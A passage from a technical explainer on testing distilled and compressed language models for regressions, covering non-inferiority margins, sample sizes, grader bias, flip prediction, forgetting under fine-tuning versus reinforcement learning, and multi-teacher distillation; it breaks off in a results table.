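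Equivalence is stricter because the whole interval must lie within the margin on both sides. With a margin of 2 points, the example fails because the student may have improved by as much as 3.2. A possible improvement is not a concern in a regression suite, so non-inferiority is usually the more suitable test.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found statistically significant differences between the languages for four models, but all were 4.8 points or less, well within the benchmark's 10-point margin. With enough items, almost any two models will differ significantly, which is another reason to decide in advance how large a difference matters.

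A margin chosen after the results are in provides no protection, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises tying the margin to something outside the experiment, such as a service agreement, instead of picking a round number. A company that could tolerate one extra failed request in 50 would set the margin at 2 percentage points. The margin for obeying a formatting instruction can reasonably be wider than the margin for refusing to help with a crime.

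*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) kept its original 5-point margin when one comparison passed only at 7, and described the result as near-parity. *PRISM* (2026) tested a 7-point margin that a reviewer had suggested after the main results were known, and labelled the analysis exploratory. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoided choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one its data supported. That is honest and useful to readers, but someone still has to decide whether a loss of that size is acceptable.

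*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) explains its 3-point margin by noting that the smallest gain from moving from a 3-billion to a 7-billion-parameter model was 5.2 points. It also checks other margins, and its verdicts hold from 2.6 to 3.1 points. This range is narrow, so a reader with a slightly different tolerance might reach different conclusions.

Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none gave a margin set in advance. Ten offered only words such as "negligible". Singh also made a mistake at first, using the largest difference that each source had reported as that source's margin, which raised the number of undersized evaluations from one to five. Singh later withdrew this version because the differences were results that nobody had adopted as tolerances.

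Even a well-chosen margin can let quality decline slowly over successive updates. If the margin is 2 points and each of five updates loses 1.5, each could pass when compared with the version before it, even though the total loss is 7.5 points. Also comparing each update with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

### How many items a test needs

The number of items depends on the margin and on churn. Singh uses the formula

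$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

where $p_d$ is the share of items expected to flip in either direction and $m$ is the margin. The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model whose loss equals the margin, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of passing one that has not changed. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items. These are the figures for a 2-point margin, at the churn Singh typically found in compressed models:

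| Benchmark | Items that flip | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 |
| MMLU (broad academic knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 |

GPQA is the hardest of the three for people, but it needs the fewest items because fewer of its answers flip. Its main set still has only 448 questions, which is too few for this margin. Many more answers may flip between a teacher and its distilled student than between a model and its compressed copy, so a team should measure $p_d$ on its own pair of models.

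Singh presents these as sample sizes for equivalence, but they are too small for that. An equivalence test must rule out both a loss and a gain larger than the margin, and at these sizes an unchanged model would pass only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% requires about 39% more items. The formula is correct for non-inferiority, so evaluators looking for regressions can use the table as it is.

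With 13% churn, as in the invented example, the formula gives about 2,010 items. The example used 1,000 items and a stricter 95% interval, so an unchanged model would pass only about 42% of the time. The student passed partly because it happened to score a point higher. Failing would have been weak evidence of a loss, and most published comparisons have a similar weakness. In 1,207 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the test could neither show a difference nor establish equivalence within 2 points.

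One way to shrink the test is to drop items whose result never flips between repeated runs. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its answers. The result never flipped on 5,604 of them. The remaining questions, just over half the test, still caught 86% and 89% of the flips in two compressed versions of the model. This makes sense for compression, which acts much like added noise. It is riskier for distillation, which can systematically change how a model handles a whole type of request. If a student starts failing items that its starting checkpoint always solved, it has clearly regressed, but this shortcut would remove those items from the test.

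### Rare failures

Some failures are unacceptable even at low rates, such as deleting a user's files or giving instructions for a weapon. Suppose a student completes 100 trials without one. If its true failure rate were $r$, the chance of a clean run would be $(1-r)^{100}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$r=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

Zero failures in 100 trials are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. The upper limit after $n$ trials without a failure is roughly $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials. A student that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 100 trials 37% of the time.

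Comparing two models on rare failures is harder still. If a student breaks three items out of 1,000 and repairs one, the one-sided p-value is 0.31, although its failure rate may have tripled. Evaluators can get more information per trial by using difficult prompts that provoke failures more often. The resulting rate describes behaviour on those prompts, and evaluators shouldn't quote it as the rate in ordinary use.

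### Many tests at once

A regression suite covers many behaviours, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that an unchanged model fails at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each result needs a p-value below 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real losses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first one that is above its threshold. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* uses Holm's method for its comparisons between adjacent compression levels.

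Kübler and colleagues instead combine benchmarks into a single decision, in three ways. The first pools all the flips as if they came from one large test, which works best when a decline affects every benchmark. The second takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a drop and uses simulation to estimate how often chance alone would produce a worst result that extreme. The third, Fisher's method, combines the separate p-values. Pooling is the least suitable for distillation, because a large mathematics test with many flips, split evenly between the two directions, can hide a loss in refusals.

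If a team releases a model only when it passes every non-inferiority test, adding tests makes a good model more likely to be blocked, without making a bad one more likely to pass. If each of 20 independent tests has an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model, that model will pass all 20 only about 1% of the time. A large suite therefore needs either more examples per test or a short list of behaviours that can block a release, with failures on the other tests leading to investigation.

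### Related items and repeated runs

The standard errors above assume that items are independent, but ten questions about the same contract are not, since a student that misreads it may fail all ten. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a clustered standard error for such tests, which include several well-known reading-comprehension benchmarks. In effect, it adds up the changes within each group and then measures how much the totals vary. If the 1,000 items in the example were ten questions on each of 100 documents, and the changes within a document had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would rise from 1.14 to about 1.9 points. The interval would then run from −2.7 to +4.7, and the student would no longer pass. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) provides a formal non-inferiority test for clustered data.

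A model's own randomness is another source of flips. Most systems choose each token partly by chance, so the same model may solve a problem on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. If both models solve an item nine times out of ten, a single run of each will show a negative flip 9% of the time, although nothing has changed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Running each item several times and comparing the average success rates reduces it. (For agents, the variation between runs is a measure of quality in its own right.)

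Turning off random sampling reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. Kübler and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice with the same command, always taking the most probable token, and 1.3% of the items flipped. Changing the hardware or the serving software, which in theory shouldn't affect the answers, flipped up to 2.8%. Rounding errors depend on the order of operations, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

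Evaluators should therefore run the starting checkpoint twice under the same conditions and count the flips between runs before interpreting the student's flips. In the example, if the two runs differed by 50 negative flips, the student's 60 would be unremarkable. If they differed by five, the student would have changed a great deal, even though its score did not fall.

Researchers disagree about whether such changes matter when accuracy stays the same. Kübler and colleagues criticize a rule, which they take from Dutta and colleagues, that treats flips on 5% of items as a warning sign. One compressed Llama model flipped on 8.7% of items with no loss of accuracy, while another flipped on 9.0% and lost 0.8 points, a highly significant drop. Such similar flip rates are a good argument against using the flip rate to test overall quality, but its excess over the background rate is still informative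 for users whose particular requests stopped working.

Training also adds randomness. In the 2021 BERT experiments, changing only the seed caused flips, so results from a single distilled student can support a claim only about that student. To support a claim about the distillation method, researchers need to repeat the distillation with different seeds.

Kübler and colleagues also tested a Llama model that had been both pruned, which removes weights, and distilled. It scored 2.6 points below the original, with flips on 21% of items and a p-value close to zero. The loss is real, but the comparison can't show whether pruning or distillation caused it. Even a tiny p-value doesn't identify the cause of a drop. In another of their tests, a compressed 70-billion-parameter model appeared to fall from 57% to 18%, but a spot check with different serving software showed a much smaller drop. They concluded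 that the first software probably had a bug.

### Graders that make mistakes

These statistical methods don't correct a faulty grader. Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in a model's GSM8K responses, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. This was one model on one task, but the change was larger than any effect of compression in the same paper.

When no exact answer exists, evaluators often use another language model as the judge. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave a worse reply after training on human preferences (not distillation). For the same pair of models on one dataset, this negative flip rate was 55.9% according to a reward model (a network trained to predict which replies people prefer), 39.9% according to GPT-4 Turbo and 24.1% according to Llama 3 70B. The graders also disagreed about whether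 adding plain distillation from the earlier model reduced the flips. On another dataset, it reduced them slightly according to Llama 3 70B but increased them according to the other two.

Random grading errors widen the interval, and adding items narrows it again, but adding items doesn't reduce a grader's bias towards one model's style. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, and a grader wrongly rejects 2% of the old model's correct answers and 6% of the student's, perhaps because the student has adopted its teacher's way of laying out an answer. The measured scores will be 78.4% and 75.2%, a false loss of 3.2 points. Testing on 100,000 items would narrow the interval around that loss but wouldn't remove it.

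The bias could equally favour the student. If the grader is the teacher or a closely related model, it may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own and so hide a regression. Using the same grader for both models is good practice, but it doesn't correct this bias. It is better to have people mark a sample of both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, and to concentrate on items the grader recorded as flips, since those determine the result.

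### Can anyone predict which items will flip?

If developers could tell in advance which requests a new model would get wrong, they could send those requests to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested this idea in a study published in August 2026. They compared five pairs of successive models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They treated a sixth pair, Llama 2 and Llama 3, separately because Llama 3 was so much stronger. The six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

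The simplest warning sign is the new model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. Sheng and Lu tested whether other signals improved on this. They tried likelihood drift, which measures how much the old and new models differ in the likelihood they assign to the same text. They also tried the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities and the distance between their internal representations.

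The added-value test checks whether a signal helps predict flips beyond what the new model's confidence already shows. It uses items that the old model got right and fits two simple statistical models, one that predicts flips from confidence alone and one that also uses the signal. It then compares the two on items that neither has seen. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip receives a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen item that did not flip. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal counts as useful only if adding it raises the score.

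No signal was best on every benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and the other signals rarely helped. The divergence between the two models' answer probabilities scored far higher, but Sheng and Lu set it aside because on a multiple-choice question it comes close to measuring the flip itself. On the harder mathematics test, likelihood drift raised the score by 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five pairs and made almost no difference for the other two. It helped most often in programming, where a confident and fluent program can still fail its tests. The programming results are shaky, because one of the two benchmarks produced only 10 to 17 negative flips per pair. Combining several signals rarely beat using the best single one.

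The test also relies on knowing which answers the old model got right, and this is usually unknown in a live system. Without that information, the confidence signal's score on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not much better than guessing. Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the best of three cases, this repaired 29% of the negative flips (only five of 17 programs) and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly because the old model failed some requests that the new one would have handled correctly. They had also chosen the signals after seeing the results. For now, these signals may help a team decide which transcripts to read first, but they can't replace a regression test.

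### Training a model to flip less

Distillation can itself reduce flips if the old model acts as a teacher. Echterhoff and colleagues tried this with adapters, which are task-specific add-ons to a base model. After an update to the base model, they trained a new adapter in the usual way and then trained it further. Where this adapter predicted the wrong token, they moved its probabilities towards the old model's, and elsewhere towards those of the ordinary new model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 with the usual training alone caused negative flips on 10.3% of items. The extra training cut this to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%.

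The gain in accuracy makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to flip. The ordinary adapter also did not get the additional round of training, so some of the improvement may have come from training for longer. The comparison doesn't show how much the old model contributed.

The method requires an additional training run for every task, using outputs from both the old and the new model. It also works poorly when the old model is weak at the task. Phi 1, a small Microsoft model, solved only 3.4% of GSM8K problems, while its successor solved 30.0%. Training the successor to behave more like Phi 1 reduced its negative flips by just 2% and lowered its accuracy to 27.0%.

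## Chat and instruction following in controlled training experiments

A statistical test can show that a student got worse without showing why. To find the cause, researchers train several copies of one starting checkpoint and change one thing between them, such as the data or the training method. If a copy trained only on documents stops following instructions, and a copy also trained on chat data still follows them, the lack of chat data is the likely cause. This conclusion applies to that model and those settings, and only if nothing else changed. The adapter comparison by Echterhoff and colleagues did not meet this condition because one adapter had trained for longer.

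In several of the experiments below, researchers fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers. This is off-policy distillation, even where they don't call it that. The models trained by reinforcement learning have no teacher and serve as a comparison.

### What chat tests measure

IFEval, the most common test of instruction following, uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. This makes scoring easy and consistent, but the program doesn't check whether the reply is any good, so a useless answer passes if it is long enough.

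AlpacaEval scores a model by the percentage of its replies that a judge model prefers to those of a reference model. This covers helpfulness and tone, which IFEval does not measure, but the result depends on the judge model's preferences.

Both normally use single requests. To test consistency over several turns, a scripted user might ask for short answers at the start and then change the subject twice, and the test would check whether the answers are still short. Such tests are harder to build because a scripted user can't react sensibly to an unexpected reply. None of the experiments on text models below includes one.

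A model can improve on one chat test while getting much worse on another, so a single test can miss the loss. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to teach it to follow checkable instructions. The smaller model's accuracy on held-out instructions of this kind rose by 25.2 points, but its AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to 23.5%.

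### Teaching a chat model a company's documents

Thinking Machines wanted a model that knew the company's internal documents and still behaved like an assistant. It started with Qwen3-8B, an open model that had already completed post-training. Training on the documents alone raised the model's score on questions about them from 18% to 43%, but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 85% to 45%.

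A common remedy is replay, which mixes data from earlier training into the new training. Thinking Machines didn't have Qwen's original data, so it took prompts from Tulu 3, an open collection for chat and instruction following, and had Qwen3-8B answer them. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved chat ability less well than Qwen3-8B's own answers. After training on a mix of 70% documents and 30% chat, the model scored 36% on knowledge and 79% on IFEval.

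The last step, on-policy distillation, used no company documents. The mixed model answered Tulu 3 prompts, and the teacher, the original Qwen3-8B, scored its tokens.

| Model | Internal knowledge | IFEval | Change in knowledge | Change in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% | | |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% | +25 | −40 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% | +18 | −6 |
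| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% | +23 | −2 |

The knowledge score rose five points in the last step, even though that step included no documents. Thinking Machines calls this positive transfer between chat and knowledge. It may be because the mixed model had already learned some of the answers but was bad at giving them when asked.

Thinking Machines also tried some simpler remedies, but none fully prevented the loss of instruction following. Mixes with at least 30% chat data preserved most of it, but no mix kept the original IFEval score. Even training on chat data alone lowered the score. In every mix, the score fell during training, then levelled off and recovered slightly as the learning rate (the size of each update) shrank towards zero. With LoRA, which restricts training to a small set of added weights, the model learned less about the company and still lost some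 of its instruction following.

A model can get worse by training on its own answers. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer Tulu 3 prompts, then fine-tuned the same model on those answers. Its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The proposed explanation is that a finite batch of answers never matches the model's probabilities exactly, so the first updates change the model slightly. From then on, the fixed answers come from an earlier version of the model, and the training is off-policy. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student keeps writing new answers and the teacher stays fixed.

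The experiment is better evidence about the data mix than about distillation. The final model had an extra round of training, and no comparison model received the same round as ordinary fine-tuning on chat data. The test on Qwen3-32B suggests that such a round would not have helped, but that model was larger and had not been trained on the documents. Thinking Machines reports applying distillation only to the model trained on mixed data, so it is unclear whether the method could repair a fall to 45%.

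Shenfeld and colleagues tried a similar repair, which they call "re-invoke", in their work on self-distillation. They taught Qwen2.5-7B three skills separately by fine-tuning it on demonstrations, then distilled from the original model on general prompts. They compared this with their own method, in which the model learns from itself with a demonstration in view. These are the IFEval scores, starting from 74.3:

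| New skill | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then re-invoke | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 35.3 | 52.9 | 66.8 |
| Tool use | 49.8 | 59.1 | 71.9 |
| Medical questions | 56.6 | 67.6 | 72.3 |

The repair recovered between 38% and 62% of the lost points, which is substantial but well short of the nearly full recovery that Thinking Machines reports. The damage here was much greater than in the mixed model, which had lost only six points. Combining replay with later distillation seems safer than relying on distillation alone to undo a collapse.

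### Is 83% different from 85%?

IFEval's public set has 541 prompts. Thinking Machines doesn't state how many it used, so suppose that each model answered the whole set once. Two points are then about 11 prompts. Treating the scores as independent gives

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{541}+\frac{0.83\times0.17}{541}}\approx 2.2\text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the change runs from about −6.4 to +2.4 points, so the distilled model may have recovered completely or may still be six points worse. With results for each prompt, a paired analysis would narrow the interval. By McNemar's test, a net loss of 11 prompts would be significant only if the two models' results differed on no more than about 31 prompts, and models with different training could easily differ on more.

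The same calculation gives the rise from 79% to 83% an interval of about −0.7 to +8.7 points, so the scores alone don't firmly establish that distillation improved IFEval at all. The fall from 85% to 79% is clearer (p ≈ 0.01), and the fall to 45% is far larger than chance would explain. The published scores are therefore much stronger evidence that document training damaged instruction following than that distillation repaired it.

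More prompts would settle the IFEval question but not the question about chat. After training with demonstrations, the self-distilled model sometimes opened a reply with "Based on the text..." when the user had supplied no text. It had learned the phrase from its teacher, which had been given a text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed the phrase by ignoring the first few tokens during training, which they call a heuristic fix. The phrase would baffle a user, but a program that counts words or commas would not detect it.

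### Plotting gain against retention

Any method can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so a score for retained behaviour means little without a score for the new skill. A plot can show both, with the new skill on the horizontal axis, the old behaviour on the vertical axis, and a point for each trained model. The best models lie towards the top right. One model dominates another if it does at least as well on both axes and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier, which represents the best available trade-offs between the new skill and the old behaviour.

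Of the four Thinking Machines models, the original scores 18 on knowledge and 85 on IFEval, the documents-only model 43 and 45, the mixed model 36 and 79, and the distilled model 41 and 83. The distilled model beats the mixed model it came from on both tests, and no other model is beaten on both. Compared with the original, the distilled model gains 23 points on knowledge and loses two on IFEval. The documents-only model gains two more points on knowledge but loses another 38 on IFEval. Few teams would accept that loss for a two-point gain, which may be noise.

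A horizontal line on the plot can mark the lowest acceptable retained score. If the team accepts a loss of three points, the line is at 82, and the distilled model scores just above it but fails a non-inferiority test because its interval extends well below the line. Error bars on the points show this interval.

Four points on the plot aren't enough to compare four methods, because changing the learning rate alone can greatly change a method's results. When Chen and colleagues lowered it for fine-tuning, the model forgot less but never reached the same score on the new task, even with more training. To compare methods, researchers have to train each one under many settings and compare the best trade-offs each achieves between learning the new task and forgetting.

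Many papers plot an average of several benchmarks on the vertical axis, which can hide a large drop on one of them. After self-distillation on science questions, the average of six older tests fell by only one point, from 65.5 to 64.5. But IFEval fell by 7.5 points, while programming rose by 3.1 and a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns rose by 2.0. Shenfeld and colleagues say their method was the only one they tested that learned without significantly degrading earlier abilities. That description is fair for the average, but a developer of a chat assistant would reasonably count the IFEval result as a regression.

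### Why on-policy training may forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used such frontiers to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model only for correct answers. For mathematics and science, supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which made it a form of off-policy distillation. They measured retention with six older benchmarks, including IFEval.

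Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while the older scores hardly changed. Fine-tuning reached similar skill levels only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with large drops in the older scores. Tuning effort doesn't explain the gap, since the listed settings allow 80 combinations for fine-tuning and ten for reinforcement learning. In a separate test of fine-tuning at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models started with higher scores but showed the same trade-off.

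The paper's explanation is that many different models can solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the original. Suppose a model gives one of four replies to a question. Three are correct, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, and the fourth is wrong, with a probability of 0.40. Rewarding every correct reply can remove the wrong one and scale up the rest in proportion, to about 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. Training the model to copy a teacher that always writes the third reply would also make it right every time, but would change it much more, raising that reply's probability from 0.05 to 1.

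KL divergence measures the difference. Let $p$ be the original probabilities, $q$ any new ones that are always correct, and $S$ the set of correct replies. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the term before it is zero when the correct replies keep their original proportions. Proportional scaling is therefore the smallest change that removes all errors. In the example, its divergence is $\log(1/0.60)\approx0.51$, compared with $\log(1/0.05)\approx3.00$ for copying the teacher. *RL's Razor* proves that reinforcement learning converges to the nearest perfect solution under conditions that neural networks don't generally satisfy. The proof therefore supports the explanation but doesn't guarantee it for a real language model.

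To test whether divergence predicts forgetting, the researchers used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It first learned to classify images of clothing and to label digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. They then trained it further on the digits and measured what it forgot about clothing. Divergence from the original network on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, divergence explained 71% of the variation.

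In the most persuasive test, fine-tuning on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. This evidence suggests that forgetting depends on how far the teacher's answers are from those the student would already give. If so, off-policy distillation should be fairly safe with a teacher close to the student and damaging with a distant one. But both tests used the small network, and the paper does not explain how a shift on one task would damage performance on another.

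Chen and colleagues reached a similar result with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained on one task at a time and measured the average change on the others, which included mathematics and two safety tests. The reinforcement learning results below come from GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: change elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: change elsewhere |
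|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | −27.8 | 18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | −38.5 | 14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | −36.4 | 60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | −5.6 | 17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | −14.6 | 8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | −29.2 | 29.2 | +0.3 |

Fine-tuning gained more than GRPO on instructions, so some of its extra loss there may be the result of learning more. That can't explain the arithmetic results, where fine-tuning gained far less and lost far more. AlpacaEval results show the same pattern. After fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles, the Llama model's win rate fell from 41.6% to zero and the Qwen model's from 36.5% to 0.4%. After GRPO, they were 42.0% and 34.6%. A win rate of zero suggests that the model had begun to treat ordinary requests as puzzles, though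 confirming this would require the transcripts.

Chen and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time to find the source of the difference. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models trained on instructions. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's relative scoring learned less but caused similarly little forgetting. Fine-tuning on correct answers written by the original model still caused severe forgetting, much as Thinking Machines found. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. Using fresh answers therefore mattered most in these experiments, and the model didn't need to write them at every step.

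Chen and colleagues' theory differs slightly from the one in *RL's Razor*. Fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL divergence, while reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the forward divergence uses samples from the target, while the reverse uses samples from the model itself. In a simulation with bell curves, Chen and colleagues represented old knowledge and a new task as two peaks. When the model had a single peak, minimizing the reverse divergence caused more forgetting than minimizing the forward. When the model had a separate peak for each, minimizing the reverse divergence moved the new peak and left the old one almost unchanged, though it also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far away.

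Self-distillation can produce fresh answers without a reward. On tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It was 1.26 for the fine-tuned model and 0.68 for the teacher, not the trained student, when given a demonstration. When they taught one model all three skills in turn, self-distillation kept the earlier skills and fine-tuning lost them. They also report that the forward divergence worked best in practice when applied to text the student had written. This suggests that the source of the text matters more than the direction of the divergence.

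The method took about 2.5 times the computation of fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on the model being able to learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it beat fine-tuning by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by four with a 7-billion-parameter model, but did worse with a 3-billion-parameter model.

### Results that don't fit

Chen and colleagues also tested whether divergence predicts forgetting and found a correlation of only 0.52. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on general knowledge, fine-tuning on its own initial answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points elsewhere. Fine-tuning on the larger model's answers gave a higher divergence, 9.2, but a smaller loss, 11.9 points. Pooling the results is a harsh test of divergence, since its values on the arithmetic task were often more than ten times those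 on the others, but this reversal occurred within one model and one task. Divergence takes little compute to monitor during training and may give an early warning, but it can't replace the regression suite.

Self-distillation can also damage the skill it is meant to teach. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained several models on mathematics, with the teacher seeing the full solution and the student writing the answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1 did about 40% worse on AIME 2024, a competition test, and about 15% worse on an easier test. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, slightly improved performance on both tests.

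The researchers trace this to lost expressions of doubt. Without help, the model used about 13,000 tokens per problem and about 180 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With the solution in view, it used about 1,900 tokens and nine such words. A student that copies this style writes as if it already knew the answer, and it stops pausing to catch its mistakes. To test the effect, they fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Answers written without help took its AIME score from 54.8 to 51.0, and answers written with the solution in view took it to 20.2. In another experiment, they penalized the doubting words during GRPO, and performance fell again, though by less. (Whether the student's stated confidence also becomes less reliable is a question of calibration.)

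This limits the claim that on-policy training is safe, because the student was trained on text it wrote itself. The outcome depends on what information the teacher has and how varied the problems are. The same method had worked well on chemistry, where the data contained only six main types of problem and the test resembled the training. The mathematics data had 14,000 problems, and the test problems were new. The two self-distillation papers also disagree about whether to update the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results by slowly updating it along with the student. Kim and colleagues got theirs by keeping it fixed, because an updated teacher grew steadily more confident and made the damage worse.

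Theory gives some reason to expect mixed results. According to *iSDFT*, ordinary self-distillation trains the student to match the teacher fully at every token, however much this changes the student. The paper proposes a target that limits the teacher's influence. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds mathematically that self-distillation and fine-tuning differ little in learning a single task. Any advantage of self-distillation would then lie mainly in retaining earlier abilities, although Shenfeld and colleagues also measured higher scores on the new skills.

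Reinforcement learning can itself cause forgetting. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both images and text. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on reasoning rewards, its performance on a perception task dropped by 7%. The model was already behind the original after about 100 steps. When they mixed general data back in and gave more weight to objectives that were still improving or unstable, the model ended about 2% above the original.

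The usual penalty for drifting from the original model applies only to the current task, so a model can stay close to its old behaviour on mathematics prompts and still change how it describes a photograph.

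## Experiments that merge several specialists into one student

The students described so far learned from one teacher at a time. A developer who wants a single model to be good at mathematics, programming and conversation often trains a specialist in each, then combines their skills in one student. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) has become a common way to do this. It also adds a new cause of regressions, because a teacher that improves the student in one domain can make it worse in another.

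### How the merge works

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe a procedure with three stages. Developers first fine-tune a base model on a broad mix of examples, which gives them the starting checkpoint. They then copy it once for each domain and train each copy with reinforcement learning suited to that domain. A mathematics specialist earns rewards for correct final answers, for example, and a software specialist for code that passes tests. Finally, they freeze the specialists and train the starting checkpoint itself as the student. Each step of this last stage runs as follows:

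1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from all the domains.
2. The student answers every prompt.
3. The program sends each answer to the specialist for that prompt's domain, which is known as routing.
4. The specialist scores each token of the answer, and the student learns from those scores as it would from a single teacher's.

Over many steps this minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{d}w_d\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_d,\;y\sim p}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t\,\|\,q_{d,t}\big)\right]$$

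Here $w_d$ is the share of prompts from domain $d$, $y$ is the student's answer to prompt $x$, and $p_t$ and $q_{d,t}$ are the next-token probabilities of the student and the specialist at position $t$. Each specialist appears only with its own prompts. As with a single teacher, nothing in the formula preserves behaviour that the prompts leave out. There is also no term that compares one specialist's corrections with another's.

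There are several older ways to combine skills. Mixed reinforcement learning does without specialists and trains one model on prompts from every domain at once. Cascade reinforcement learning takes the domains in turn, so a later stage can erode what an earlier one taught. In off-policy fine-tuning, the specialists write answers and the student learns from the pooled text. Weight merging needs no further training. If $\theta_0$ is the starting checkpoint and $\theta_d$ a specialist, the merged model is

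$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_d\lambda_d(\theta_d-\theta_0)$$

A plain average of three specialists sets every $\lambda_d$ to 1/3, which shrinks each specialist's changes to a third of their size. A variant called task arithmetic lets developers choose larger values.

### The comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B

Ma and colleagues compared these methods on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. They used three domains: mathematics (two years of the AIME competition), instruction following (IFEval and the harder IFBench) and software engineering (SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real bugs). Since the specialists had improved by very different amounts, they put the results on a common scale. For a domain in which the starting checkpoint scores $s_0$, the specialist $s_T$ and the merged model $s$, the normalized score is

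$$\tilde{s}=\frac{s-s_0}{s_T-s_0}$$

A model that learned nothing scores 0, one that matches the specialist scores 1, and a negative value means a regression from the starting checkpoint. These are the scores by domain, calculated from the published accuracies:

| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
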